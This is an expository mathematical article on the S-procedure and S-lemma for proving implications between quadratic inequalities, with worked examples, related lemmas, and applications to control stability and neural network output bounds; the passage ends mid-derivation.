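# The S-procedure: proving claims about nonlinear systems and neural networks with quadratic constraints

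## Quadratic inequalities and the idea of the S-procedure

The S-procedure is a method for proving that one quadratic inequality follows from others. Control engineers have used it since the 1940s to prove that nonlinear systems are stable, and researchers now use it to prove that a neural network's output stays within set limits. The method replaces a check at infinitely many points with a search for a few nonnegative numbers, which a computer can do efficiently.

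The question that Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, put at the start of the theory is when a quadratic inequality is a consequence of other quadratic inequalities. A quadratic function of several variables is a sum of squares of the variables, products of two variables, linear terms and a constant, each with its own coefficient. Let $x$ stand for a list of $n$ real numbers, let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the quadratic functions that describe what is already known about $x$, and let $f$ be the quadratic function in the claim. The implication to prove is

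$$g_1(x)\le 0,\ \dots,\ g_m(x)\le 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x)\ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Equivalently, no counterexample exists, meaning no point $x$ satisfies all the constraints and makes $f(x)$ negative. Small cases can be settled by inspection, such as the fact that $x^2\le 1$ implies $x\le 1$. Inspection doesn't work with a hundred variables and several hundred constraints.

### Where such implications come from

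Few machines are quadratic. A typical control system has linear parts, which are easy to analyse, joined to a few nonlinear components, which are not. Take a motor that saturates. Asked for a voltage $v$ between $-1$ and $1$, it delivers $w=v$; asked for more, it stays at the limit. The graph of $w$ against $v$ has two corners, and no single quadratic equation describes it. But every pair $(v,w)$ that the motor can produce satisfies

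$$w(w-v)\le 0,$$

because $w$ has the same sign as $v$ and is never larger in size. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies the same inequality, and so does the ReLU function $\max(0,v)$. Neural networks apply functions like these two at each of their neurons.

An analyst can therefore replace the component with the inequality. Any claim that holds for all pairs with $w(w-v)\le 0$ also holds for the motor, because all of the motor's pairs satisfy this inequality. But some pairs that the motor never produces, such as $v=1$, $w=\tfrac12$, satisfy it too, so a claim that is true of the motor may be false for this larger set.

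The same trick works for a component that nobody has measured precisely. Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009), a lecture from a course on dynamical systems, treats a system whose motion depends on a linear term plus an unknown nonlinear term $z=g(x)$. The analysis assumes only that $\|z\|\le\gamma\|x\|$ for a known number $\gamma$. Squaring both sides gives $\|z\|^2-\gamma^2\|x\|^2\le 0$, a quadratic inequality in $x$ and $z$.

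A safety requirement then becomes the claim $f$. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) describes a network's permitted inputs and each of its neurons by quadratic inequalities, then checks whether the output $y$ must satisfy $a^\top y\le b$. The claim is $f=b-a^\top y\ge 0$, and the inequalities for the inputs and neurons are the constraints. The S-procedure turns this check into a matrix condition. Much of the paper concerns finding tighter inequalities for components such as saturation and the hyperbolic tangent when the input stays in a bounded range, since loose inequalities are one of the main reasons such proofs fail.

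### Quadratic functions as matrices

Computers handle these implications through matrices. Any quadratic function $f(x)=x^\top A x+b^\top x+c$, with $A$ a symmetric matrix, equals a single symmetric matrix acting on the vector $(1,x)$:

$$f(x)=\begin{bmatrix}1\\x\end{bmatrix}^\top H_f\begin{bmatrix}1\\x\end{bmatrix},\qquad H_f=\begin{bmatrix}c & \tfrac12 b^\top\\ \tfrac12 b & A\end{bmatrix}.$$

The extra entry 1 is there to carry the linear terms and the constant. In one variable, $x^2-1$ and $d-x$ have the matrices

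$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}d&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Adding two quadratic functions adds their matrices, and multiplying a function by a number multiplies its matrix by that number.

A symmetric matrix $M$ is *positive semidefinite*, written $M\succeq 0$, if $z^\top M z\ge 0$ for every vector $z$. For a 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries $p$ and $r$ and off-diagonal entry $q$, this amounts to three conditions: $p\ge0$, $r\ge0$ and $pr\ge q^2$. So

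$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, and indeed $2z_1^2+2z_1z_2+z_2^2=z_1^2+(z_1+z_2)^2$ is never negative. Swap in diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 2 and the property is gone, although every entry is still positive: the vector $(1,-1)$ gives $1-4+1=-2$.

The inequality $f(x)\ge0$ holds for every $x$ exactly when $H_f\succeq0$. If $H_f\succeq0$, then $f(x)\ge0$ for every $x$, because the vectors $(1,x)$ are among the vectors $z$ in the definition. Conversely, suppose $z^\top H_f z<0$ for some $z$. If the first entry of $z$ is not zero, dividing $z$ by that entry gives a vector $(1,x)$ at which $f$ is negative. If the first entry is zero, we can change it slightly to make it nonzero while keeping $z^\top H_f z$ negative, and then divide as before.

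A *linear matrix inequality*, or LMI, is the requirement that a matrix be positive semidefinite when its entries depend on some unknowns in an affine way (linear terms plus constants). The example in Stanford's lecture, with the unknowns renamed $t_1,t_2,t_3$, is

$$\begin{bmatrix}t_1+t_2&t_2+1\\t_2+1&t_3\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

By the 2×2 test, it means $t_1+t_2\ge0$, $t_3\ge0$ and $(t_1+t_2)\,t_3\ge(t_2+1)^2$. The last condition has a curved boundary, so an LMI can express more than a finite list of linear inequalities can. The region the LMI defines is still convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. This is because $z^\top M z\ge0$ is a linear inequality in the unknowns for each fixed $z$, and the LMI requires it for every $z$.

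A *semidefinite program*, or SDP, is the minimisation of a linear function subject to LMIs. A small one is to minimise $s+t$ subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix}s&1\\1&t\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The constraint means that $s$ and $t$ are nonnegative with $st\ge1$, so the smallest possible value of $s+t$ is 2, at $s=t=1$. Because the region is convex and the sum is linear, any local minimum is also a global minimum. Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods for such problems in the late 1980s. These methods find the global optimum to high accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

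### Why the direct question is hard

No comparable algorithm is known for the implication itself, because quadratic constraints can encode yes-or-no choices. For example, $x_i^2-1\le0$ and $1-x_i^2\le0$ together mean $x_i^2=1$, so $x_i$ must be either $1$ or $-1$.

With variables like that, an implication between quadratics can express the maximum-cut problem. The task there is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Give each node the value $1$ or $-1$ according to its group. A link between nodes $i$ and $j$ runs across the split when $x_ix_j=-1$, so the number of links across is the sum of $\tfrac12(1-x_ix_j)$ over all links. The statement that no split cuts more than $k$ links is then

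$$k-\tfrac12\sum_{\text{links } ij}(1-x_ix_j)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{whenever every } x_i^2=1.$$

With a fast way to check such implications, we could solve maximum cut by trying one $k$ after another. Maximum cut is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open P versus NP question.

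Forbidding constraints like $1-x_i^2\le0$, which exclude the middle of the permitted range, does not remove the difficulty. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, explains that maximising a convex (bowl-shaped) quadratic function over the cube $|x_i|\le1$ is equivalent to the yes-or-no problem, because the maximum always occurs at a corner of the cube. The constraints here are convex, so the difficulty comes entirely from the claim. Pólik and Terlaky note more generally that quadratic problems include integer programming (optimisation over whole numbers), so there is little hope of a result that covers every case.

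### The S-procedure

The S-procedure replaces the hard question with an easier one, whose positive answer is enough. Look for numbers $y_1,\dots,y_m\ge0$, called *multipliers*, such that

$$f(x)+\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,g_i(x)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } x.$$

If such multipliers exist, the implication is true. To see this, take any $x$ that satisfies the constraints. Each $y_ig_i(x)$ is then a nonnegative number times a number that is at most zero, so the sum is at most zero, and

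$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x)+\sum_i y_i\,g_i(x)\ \ge\ 0.$$

That is the whole proof. It uses nothing about quadratics and has no exceptions, so the S-procedure never certifies a falsehood.

Quadratics matter for the search. The new condition has to hold at every $x$, with no constraints attached, and for a quadratic function that is the same as a matrix being positive semidefinite. Write $H_i$ for the matrix of $g_i$. The condition becomes

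$$H_f+y_1H_1+\dots+y_mH_m\succeq0,\qquad y_1,\dots,y_m\ge0,$$

which is an LMI in the multipliers. If $f$ also contains an unknown bound that enters linearly, a semidefinite program can look for the best bound and the multipliers together.

The multipliers that the solver returns form a *certificate*. Anyone can check it without rerunning the solver, by adding up the matrices with the multipliers as weights and confirming that the result is positive semidefinite.

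The opposite sign convention is about as common in the literature as this one. Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006), in *On the S-procedure and some variants*, write the constraints as $q_i(x)\ge0$ and require $q_0(x)-\sum_i s_iq_i(x)\ge0$, with $s_i\ge0$. Setting $f=q_0$, $g_i=-q_i$ and $y_i=s_i$ converts their version to the one above.

### A worked example

Suppose that $x^2\le1$, and pretend not to know how large $x$ can be. The aim is to find the smallest $d$ for which the S-procedure can prove $x\le d$. The constraint is $g(x)=x^2-1\le0$, the claim is $f(x)=d-x\ge0$, and there is one multiplier $y\ge0$. The requirement is

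$$d-x+y(x^2-1)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } x,$$

or, in matrix form,

$$\begin{bmatrix}d-y&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&y\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The 2×2 test gives $d-y\ge0$, $y\ge0$ and $y(d-y)\ge\tfrac14$. The last of these rules out $y=0$, so dividing by $y$ is safe, and the smallest $d$ that a given multiplier can prove is

$$d=y+\frac{1}{4y}.$$

Every positive $y$ therefore gives a valid upper bound on $x$. Both $y=1$ and $y=\tfrac14$ give $x\le1.25$, while $y=0.1$ gives only $x\le2.6$. The expression is smallest at $y=\tfrac12$, where $d=1$, the best possible bound.

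With these values the certificate can be read off by eye, because

$$1-x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2,$$

and a square is never negative. It also helps to picture the requirement as $x\le d+y(x^2-1)$: a parabola has to lie on or above the straight line $x$ everywhere, including outside the interval from $-1$ to $1$, where the claim itself demands nothing. For a given $y$, the lowest such parabola touches the line at $x=1/(2y)$. With $y=1$ it touches at $\tfrac12$, inside the interval, and with $y=\tfrac14$ at 2, outside it. The bound is tight only when the parabola touches at $x=1$, the point where $x$ really is largest.

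The multiplier also measures how much the bound depends on its constraint, at least for small changes. If the constraint loosens to $x^2\le1+u$ for some $u\ge0$, the same certificate gives $x\le1+\tfrac12u$. For $u=0.21$, this bound is 1.105, while the true maximum is 1.1.

### When the search fails

If $d=0.9$ in the example, no multiplier exists, because $y+1/(4y)$ is never less than 1. The claim is false in this case, since $x=1$ is a counterexample. In general, though, a claim can be true even when no multiplier exists.

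Pólik and Terlaky give a simple case where it does not. If $u^2\ge1$, $v^2\ge1$, $u\ge0$ and $v\ge0$, then both numbers are at least 1, and so $uv\ge1$. To prove this, the S-procedure would need nonnegative multipliers with

$$uv-1+y_1(1-u^2)+y_2(1-v^2)-y_3u-y_4v\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } u,v.$$

Setting $v=0$ leaves $-1+y_1+y_2-y_1u^2-y_3u$, which goes to minus infinity for large $u$ of one sign or the other unless $y_1=y_3=0$. The same argument with $u=0$ shows that $y_2=y_4=0$. This leaves only $uv-1$, which equals $-1$ at $u=v=0$. So no multipliers work, even though the claim is true.

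Finding suitable multipliers proves the claim, but failing to find them leaves it open, and showing that it is false requires a counterexample found by other means. Derinkuyu and Pınar call the S-procedure *lossless* in the special cases where the multipliers exist whenever the implication is true; another term is *exact*. Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971 that the S-procedure is lossless for a single constraint, under a mild condition.

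### The linear case: the Farkas lemma

For linear inequalities the method is always lossless. That is the content of the Farkas lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. Suppose that $f$ and all the $g_i$ are affine and that at least one point satisfies the constraints. Then $f(x)\ge0$ follows from the constraints if and only if there are multipliers $y_i\ge0$ for which $f+\sum_iy_ig_i$ is nonnegative everywhere. An affine function can only be nonnegative everywhere if it is constant, so the variables have to cancel completely. From $u\ge1$ and $v\ge1$, for instance, follows $u+v\ge2$, and multipliers of 1 and 1 prove it:

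$$(u+v-2)+(1-u)+(1-v)=0.$$

The product $uv\ge1$ follows from the same two facts, but no such cancellation is available for it.

Convexity accounts for much of the difference. Pólik and Terlaky state a more general Farkas theorem, which covers all convex functions $f$ and $g_i$ provided that some point satisfies every constraint strictly, with $g_i(x)<0$ (the *Slater condition*). The proof considers the set of all lists of numbers $(r,s_1,\dots,s_m)$ for which some $x$ has $f(x)<r$ and $g_i(x)\le s_i$ for all $i$. A counterexample to the claim exists exactly when this set contains the origin. If there is no counterexample and the set is convex, some hyperplane (a line when there is one constraint, a plane when there are two) separates the set from the origin. The coefficients of that hyperplane, rescaled so that $f$ has weight 1, are the multipliers. The Slater condition ensures that the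 weight of $f$ is not zero.

When quadratic functions are not convex, their set of values can be nonconvex too, and the origin can then lie outside the set without a separating hyperplane. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that rule this out when there are several constraints. A single quadratic constraint needs no extra conditions because the set of values is convex even when neither function is.

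## One constraint: the S-lemma

With a single constraint, an unsuccessful search for a multiplier disproves the claim. This is Yakubovich's theorem of 1971, now called the S-lemma. Let $f$ and $g$ be quadratic functions of $n$ variables, and suppose that $g(\bar x)<0$ for at least one point $\bar x$. Then the following two statements are either both true or both false:

1. $f(x)\ge0$ for every $x$ with $g(x)\le0$.
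2. There is a number $y\ge0$ such that $f(x)+y\,g(x)\ge0$ for every $x$.

The assumption about $\bar x$ is the Slater condition for one constraint. Statement 2 implies statement 1 by the short argument of the previous section, so all the work lies in the other direction. Hauser, in *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus*, points out that neither function has to be convex. Take the constraint $1-x_1x_2\le0$, which only points in two separate regions satisfy, one with both coordinates positive and one with both negative. The claim is that $x_1^2+3x_1x_2+x_2^2\ge5$ in both regions. This $f$ isn't convex either, because it falls along the direction $(1,-1)$. A multiplier exists all the same, namely $y=5$:

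$$x_1^2+3x_1x_2+x_2^2-5+5(1-x_1x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

### Dines's theorem

Yakubovich began with two *homogeneous* quadratic functions, $f(x)=x^\top Ax$ and $g(x)=x^\top Bx$, which have no linear or constant terms. For these he could use a theorem that Lloyd Dines had published in 1941. Dines showed that the set $M$ of all points $(f(x),g(x))$ in the plane, with $x$ ranging over $\mathbb R^n$, is convex for any matrices $A$ and $B$. Derinkuyu and Pınar trace the idea back to Otto Toeplitz and Felix Hausdorff, who proved a similar result for complex matrices in 1918 and 1919.

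To prove it, take two points $p$ and $q$ of $M$, produced by the vectors $x_p$ and $x_q$. We must show that the segment between them lies in $M$. Multiplying $x$ by a number $t$ multiplies both $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ by $t^2$, so $M$ contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. If $p$ and $q$ lie on a common line through the origin, the rays through them cover the segment.

Otherwise, look at the vectors $x_p\cos\theta+x_q\sin\theta$. Expanding the two quadratics and using the double-angle formulas shows that such a vector produces the pair

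$$\tfrac12(p+q)+\tfrac12(p-q)\cos2\theta+w\sin2\theta,\qquad w=(x_p^\top Ax_q,\ x_p^\top Bx_q).$$

As $\theta$ varies, this point moves around an ellipse, possibly a flattened one, centred at the midpoint of $p$ and $q$, which lie at opposite ends of it. The line through $p$ and $q$ cuts the ellipse into two arcs, one of which lies on that line or beyond it, as seen from the origin. As a point follows this arc from $p$ to $q$, its direction from the origin passes through every direction in between, so every ray from the origin through a point of the segment also meets the arc. The arc belongs to $M$, and $M$ contains whole rays, so the segment belongs to $M$ too. Pólik and Terlaky give the same argument in formulas.

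### From a line to a multiplier

We can draw $M$ with $g$ on the horizontal axis and $f$ on the vertical one. A counterexample to the claim would be a point of $M$ in the lower left quadrant, where $g\le0$ and $f<0$. If the claim is true, $M$ and this quadrant have no point in common. Both are convex, so some line separates them. The line must pass through the origin, because $M$ contains the origin and the quadrant comes arbitrarily close to it.

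In symbols, there are numbers $a$ and $b$, not both zero, for which $af+bg$ is at least zero on $M$ and at most zero on the quadrant. The quadrant contains the point with $f=-1$ and $g=0$, so $a\ge0$. It also contains the points with $f=-\varepsilon$ and $g=-1$ for every small $\varepsilon>0$, which gives $b\ge-a\varepsilon$ and therefore $b\ge0$.

If $a>0$, dividing by $a$ gives

$$f(x)+y\,g(x)\ge0\quad\text{for every }x,\qquad y=\frac ba\ge0,$$

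and the line has slope $-y$. If $a=0$, the line is vertical. Then $b>0$ and $b\,g(x)\ge0$ for every $x$, so $g$ is never negative. The Slater condition rules this out, since $g(\bar x)<0$. That proves the lemma for homogeneous functions.

### One more variable for the general case

When $f$ and $g$ have linear terms and constants, the set of pairs may not be convex, in which case the argument fails at its first step. Wang, Sheu and Nguyen (2026), in *Last two pieces of the puzzle for unsolvability of a system*, give the example $f=-x_1^2+x_2^2+1$ and $g=2x_1-x_2$. Its pairs fill the region $f\ge1-\tfrac13g^2$, on and above a parabola that opens downwards.

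Yakubovich got around this by adding a variable $\tau$. If $f(x)=x^\top Ax+b^\top x+c$, define

$$F(x,\tau)=x^\top Ax+\tau\,b^\top x+\tau^2c,$$

and define $G$ from $g$ in the same way. Both are homogeneous in the $n+1$ variables. Setting $\tau=1$ gives back $f$ and $g$, and for any $\tau\ne0$ we have $F(x,\tau)=\tau^2f(x/\tau)$.

The homogeneous lemma requires that the new functions have no counterexample either. Suppose they had one, a point where $F(x,\tau)<0$ and $G(x,\tau)\le0$. If $\tau\neq0$, then $x/\tau$ is a counterexample to the original claim. If $\tau=0$, only the quadratic terms are left, so in the direction $x$ the quadratic term of $f$ is negative and that of $g$ is at most zero. Along the line $\bar x+\lambda x$ through the Slater point $\bar x$, the function $f$ goes to minus infinity both ways, and $g$ equals $g(\bar x)$ plus a term linear in $\lambda$ and a quadratic term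 that is never positive. The linear term is also never positive in at least one direction along the line, so $g$ stays at or below $g(\bar x)<0$ there. Far enough in that direction $f$ is negative too, which gives a counterexample to the original claim. So $F$ and $G$ have no counterexample, and the homogeneous lemma gives a $y\ge0$ with $F+yG\ge0$ everywhere. Setting $\tau=1$ completes the proof, which uses the Slater condition twice.

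A different repair is to enlarge the set of pairs, as in the proof of the Farkas theorem, by adding every pair that is at least as large in both coordinates as some pair already in the set. In the example of Wang and colleagues, this turns the region above the parabola into the whole plane, which is convex. The enlarged set is convex for any two quadratic functions. Hoang Tuy and Hoang Duong Tuan gave a proof of this in 2013, and Nguyen and colleagues close a gap in it. Another proof uses rank-one matrices, which come up in the next section.

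### What goes wrong without a strict point

The smallest example has one variable, with the constraint $x^2\le0$ and the claim $x\ge0$. The claim is true because only $x=0$ satisfies the constraint. But $x+yx^2=x(1+yx)$ is negative for $-1/y<x<0$ if $y>0$, and for all negative $x$ if $y=0$, so no multiplier works. In the picture, the pairs form a sideways parabola, $g=f^2$, that touches the vertical axis at the origin. That axis is the only line that separates the parabola from the forbidden quadrant, and a vertical line yields no multiplier.

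Loosening the constraint a little brings the multiplier back, at a price. From $x^2\le\delta^2$ it follows that $x\ge-\delta$, and the certificate is

$$x+\delta+\frac1{2\delta}\,(x^2-\delta^2)=\frac{(x+\delta)^2}{2\delta}.$$

The multiplier $1/(2\delta)$ grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. If a constraint can be satisfied only by a small margin, a solver may therefore need very large multipliers even where the lemma applies.

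Xia, Wang and Sheu (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, cite two results of Vaithilingam Jeyakumar and colleagues about this situation. If some point satisfies $g\le0$ but none satisfies it strictly, there is always at least one quadratic function $f$ for which the equivalence fails. (If no point satisfies $g\le0$ at all, the equivalence may still hold, as it does for $g=x^2+1$.) But an approximate certificate survives: for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\lambda\ge0$ such that

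$$f(x)+\lambda g(x)+\varepsilon(\|x\|^2+1)\ge0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

In the example, $\lambda=1/(4\varepsilon)$ is enough.

Constraints without a strict point come up in practice. *A Matrix Finsler's Lemma with Applications to Data-Driven Control* (van Waarde and Camlibel, 2021) studies how to design controllers from measurements of a system whose equations are unknown. A bound on the measurement noise gives a quadratic constraint on the systems that could have produced the data. When the noise bound is zero, this constraint has no strict point, and a matrix version of the S-lemma no longer shows that the design condition is necessary, so the paper proves a separate lemma for exact data.

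### A product on the unit disc

How large can $x_1x_2$ be when $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$? The constraint is convex but the claim, $f=d-x_1x_2\ge0$, is not. The centre of the disc satisfies the constraint strictly, so the S-lemma applies, and the best bound that a multiplier can prove must be the true maximum. The requirement is

$$d-x_1x_2+y(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)\ge0\quad\text{for all }x_1,x_2.$$

There are no linear terms, so this separates into a condition on the constant and one on the squares and products:

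$$d-y\ge0,\qquad\begin{bmatrix}y&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&y\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The matrix condition means $y\ge\tfrac12$, and then $d\ge y$ gives $d=\tfrac12$ as the smallest provable bound. The certificate is

$$\tfrac12-x_1x_2+\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

It vanishes on the line $x_1=x_2$, which meets the edge of the disc at two opposite points, and $x_1x_2=\tfrac12$ at both.

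At distance $r$ from the centre, $g=r^2-1$, and $x_1x_2$ takes every value from $-\tfrac12r^2$ to $\tfrac12r^2$. With $d=\tfrac12$, the pairs $(g,f)$ therefore fill a wedge with its tip at $g=-1$, $f=\tfrac12$. The wedge's lower edge, $f=-\tfrac12g$, is the separating line. It passes through the origin, and its slope is minus the multiplier. With any smaller $d$, the wedge moves down into the forbidden quadrant, so no line can separate the two.

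### The trust-region problem

The disc example is a small case of a problem that optimisation software solves all the time. To minimise a complicated function, many algorithms approximate it near the current point by a quadratic model, then minimise the model over a ball small enough for the approximation to be reliable. This is the *trust-region problem*:

$$\text{minimise } x^\top Ax+a^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x\|^2\le r^2 .$$

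If $A$ has negative eigenvalues, the model isn't convex, and a method that only ever moves downhill can stop at a point that is not the global minimum. But a number $d$ is a lower bound exactly when $x^\top Ax+a^\top x-d\ge0$ on the ball, which is an implication with one constraint, and the centre of the ball is a strict point. The minimum is therefore the answer to a semidefinite program, an instance of the one that Xia and colleagues write down for any single quadratic constraint:

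$$\text{maximise } d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{bmatrix}-d-yr^2&\tfrac12a^\top\\\tfrac12a&A+yI\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\quad y\ge0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It has two unknowns, however many variables the original problem has.

The S-lemma also gives a test for whether a particular point $x^*$ in the ball is a global minimum. Suppose that it is, with value $d$, and let $y$ be the multiplier that proves the bound $d$. At $x^*$ the certificate equals $y(\|x^*\|^2-r^2)$, which is at most zero. The certificate is nowhere negative, so it must be zero there, and $x^*$ minimises it over the whole space. This gives three conditions:

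$$2(A+yI)x^*+a=0,\qquad y(\|x^*\|^2-r^2)=0,\qquad A+yI\succeq0 .$$

Conversely, if some $y\ge0$ satisfies all three, then $x^*$ is a global minimum. Nguyen and colleagues obtain the conditions in this way, as part of a more general result for balls cut by linear inequalities. The first two are the ordinary conditions of calculus, which saddle points can also meet. In the disc example, where the function to minimise is $-x_1x_2$, the origin meets both with $y=0$ but fails the third because $A$ has a negative eigenvalue.

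*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) shows that a change of variables makes such a problem convex. Rotating the coordinates makes $A$ diagonal, with entries $\lambda_i$, so the objective becomes a sum of terms $\lambda_ix_i^2+b_ix_i$, where the $b_i$ are the rotated linear coefficients. Changing the sign of one $x_i$ affects only its linear term and keeps the point in the ball, so at some best point each $x_i$ is zero or has the opposite sign to $b_i$. Only the squares $z_i=x_i^2$ are then left to find. The terms become $\lambda_iz_i-|b_i|\sqrt{z_i}$, which are convex in $z_i$ even when $\lambda_i$ is negative, and the ball becomes the linear constraint $\sum z_i\le r^2$ with $z_i\ge0$.

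### Finsler's lemma and other close relatives

Several older and newer theorems closely resemble the S-lemma but differ in which inequalities are strict, whether the constraint is an equation, and which signs the multiplier may take. Wang and colleagues compare most of them. The table gives the statements for homogeneous $f$ and $g$, and the last column shows whether the same equivalence holds with linear terms and constants.

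| Theorem | No $x$ satisfies | Equivalent certificate | Extra condition | General quadratics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-lemma | $f<0$ and $g\le0$ | $f+yg\ge0$ everywhere, $y\ge0$ | $g$ negative somewhere | yes |
| Finsler's lemma, strict | $f\le0$ and $g=0$, apart from $x=0$ | $f+yg>0$ for all $x\ne0$, $y$ of either sign | none | no |
| Finsler's lemma, nonstrict | $f<0$ and $g=0$ | $f+yg\ge0$ everywhere, $y$ of either sign | $g$ takes both signs | with one exception |
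| Two nonstrict inequalities | $f\le0$ and $g\le0$, apart from $x=0$ | $y_0f+y_1g>0$ for all $x\ne0$, $y_0,y_1\ge0$ | none | no |
| Yuan's lemma | $f<0$ and $g<0$ | $y_0f+y_1g\ge0$ everywhere, $y_0,y_1\ge0$, not both zero | none | yes |

Yuan's lemma (1990) doesn't need the Slater condition because it allows the weight of $f$ to be zero. In the example with $x^2\le0$, its certificate is $0\cdot x+1\cdot x^2\ge0$, which is true but can't be used to prove $x\ge0$.

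Paul Finsler's lemma dates from 1936, well before the S-lemma. In its strict form, $x^\top Ax>0$ for every nonzero $x$ with $x^\top Bx=0$ if and only if some combination $A+yB$ is *positive definite*, meaning that $z^\top(A+yB)z>0$ for every nonzero $z$. Eugenio Calabi found a closely related theorem in 1964. With at least three variables, two quadratic forms have no common zero except $x=0$ exactly when some combination of their matrices is positive definite. This is false with two variables. For example, $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are both zero only at the origin, but the diagonal entries of any combination of their matrices add up to zero, so no combination is positive definite.

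Control engineers mostly use Finsler's lemma with a linear constraint $Cx=0$, as in *Existence of Continuous or Constant Finsler's Variables for Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2017). Since $Cx=0$ is the same as $x^\top C^\top Cx=0$, the claim that $x^\top Qx>0$ for all nonzero $x$ with $Cx=0$ holds exactly when $Q+yC^\top C$ is positive definite for some $y$. The constraint $\|Cx\|^2\le0$ has no strict point, but the equivalence still holds because the inequality in the claim is strict. With a nonstrict claim, it can fail. Xia and colleagues give an example that amounts to $f=x_1x_2$ and $g=x_1^2$. Here $f=0$ wherever $g=0$, yet $x_1x_2+yx_1^2$ takes negative values for every $y$. This is the earlier counterexample, $x$ and $x^2$, with the extra variable added.

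The *S-lemma with equality* extends the nonstrict form of Finsler's lemma to general quadratic functions $f$ and $h$. Pólik and Terlaky stated it for a constraint function $h$ that is strictly convex or strictly concave and takes both positive and negative values. Xia and colleagues assumed only that $h$ takes both signs. They showed that $f\ge0$ wherever $h=0$ if and only if $f+yh\ge0$ everywhere for some real $y$, except when $h$ is affine, the matrix of $f$'s quadratic terms has exactly one negative eigenvalue, and $f$ is nonnegative on the plane $h=0$. An example of this exception is $f=x_1^2-x_2^2$ with $h=x_2$. On the line $x_2=0$, $f$ equals $x_1^2$, but $f+yx_2$ takes negative values for every $y$ because the linear term $yx_2$ can't cancel $-x_2^2$.

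The equality version works on the unit sphere, where $h=\|x\|^2-1$, but the multiplier may need to be negative. To bound $x^\top Ax$ from below by $d$ on the sphere, we need $A+yI\succeq0$ and $d\le-y$. The best bound is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$, attained when $y$ is minus that eigenvalue, so $y$ is negative whenever $A$ is positive definite. Xia and colleagues also use the equality version to minimise $f$ over a band $l\le h(x)\le u$. If $f$ is convex and has an unconstrained minimiser inside the band, that minimiser solves the problem. Otherwise, the optimal value is the smaller of the optimal values for $h=l$ and $h=u$.

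A strict claim about general quadratics can be true without having a strict certificate. Wang and colleagues give the example $f=x_1^2-x_1x_2+1$ and $g=x_1x_2-1$. If $g=0$, then $x_1\ne0$ and $f=x_1^2>0$, so the strict claim holds. But the only multiplier that makes $f+yg$ nonnegative everywhere is $y=1$, and it gives $x_1^2$, which is zero when $x_1=0$. The same pair shows why the theorem with two nonstrict inequalities needs homogeneous functions. No point has both $f\le0$ and $g\le0$, but no nonnegative combination of $f$ and $g$ is positive everywhere.

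For the equality constraint, Wang and colleagues add a second step to the certificate. At a point with $f\le0$ and $g=0$, the sum $f+g=x_1^2$ would have to be zero, so $x_1=0$. But $g=-1$ wherever $x_1=0$, so no such point exists. They prove that, when $g$ takes both signs, every true claim of this strict kind has either a strictly positive certificate or a two-step one like this, unless the surface $g=0$ separates the set where $f\le0$ into two pieces. This separation can occur only when $g$ is affine and $f$ is not convex.

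## Several constraints: when the S-procedure loses information

With two constraints the S-lemma can fail, even in one variable. Suppose that $x^2\le1$ and $x\ge0$. Then $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so $x-x^2\ge0$, and $x=\tfrac12$ satisfies both constraints strictly. To prove a lower bound $d$ on $x-x^2$, the S-procedure needs $y_1,y_2\ge0$ with

$$x-x^2-d+y_1(x^2-1)-y_2x\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

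The coefficient of $x^2$ is $y_1-1$, so $y_1\ge1$. At $x=0$ the left side equals $-d-y_1$, so $d\le-y_1\le-1$. The multipliers $y_1=y_2=1$ achieve $d=-1$, so this is the best lower bound the S-procedure can prove here. The true minimum is 0, which leaves a gap of 1.

If we turn the linear constraint around, to $x\le0$, the gap disappears. The minimum of $x-x^2$ between $-1$ and 0 is $-2$, and $y_1=\tfrac32$, $y_2=0$ prove it:

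$$x-x^2+2+\tfrac32(x^2-1)=\tfrac12(x+1)^2.$$

Nguyen and colleagues use these two problems to show that the enlarged set of values from the Farkas proof can be convex for one pair of constraints and nonconvex for a very similar pair.

### Counterexamples on average

We can see why the S-procedure fails here by taking averages. Let $x$ be $1$ or $-1$ with probability $\tfrac12$ each. Then $x^2-1$ and $-x$ are both zero on average, so both constraints hold on average, but the average of $x-x^2$ is $-1$. The average of $f+\sum y_ig_i$ is therefore $-1$ for any multipliers $y_i$. If some multipliers made this sum nonnegative everywhere, its average would be nonnegative too, so no such multipliers exist.

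The same argument works for any number of constraints. If a random point satisfies every constraint on average and makes $f$ negative on average, then no multipliers can prove the claim, even if no single point is a counterexample.

The average of a quadratic function depends only on the averages of the variables and of their products. We can collect these in one matrix,

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}1&\bar x^\top\\ \bar x&X\end{bmatrix},$$

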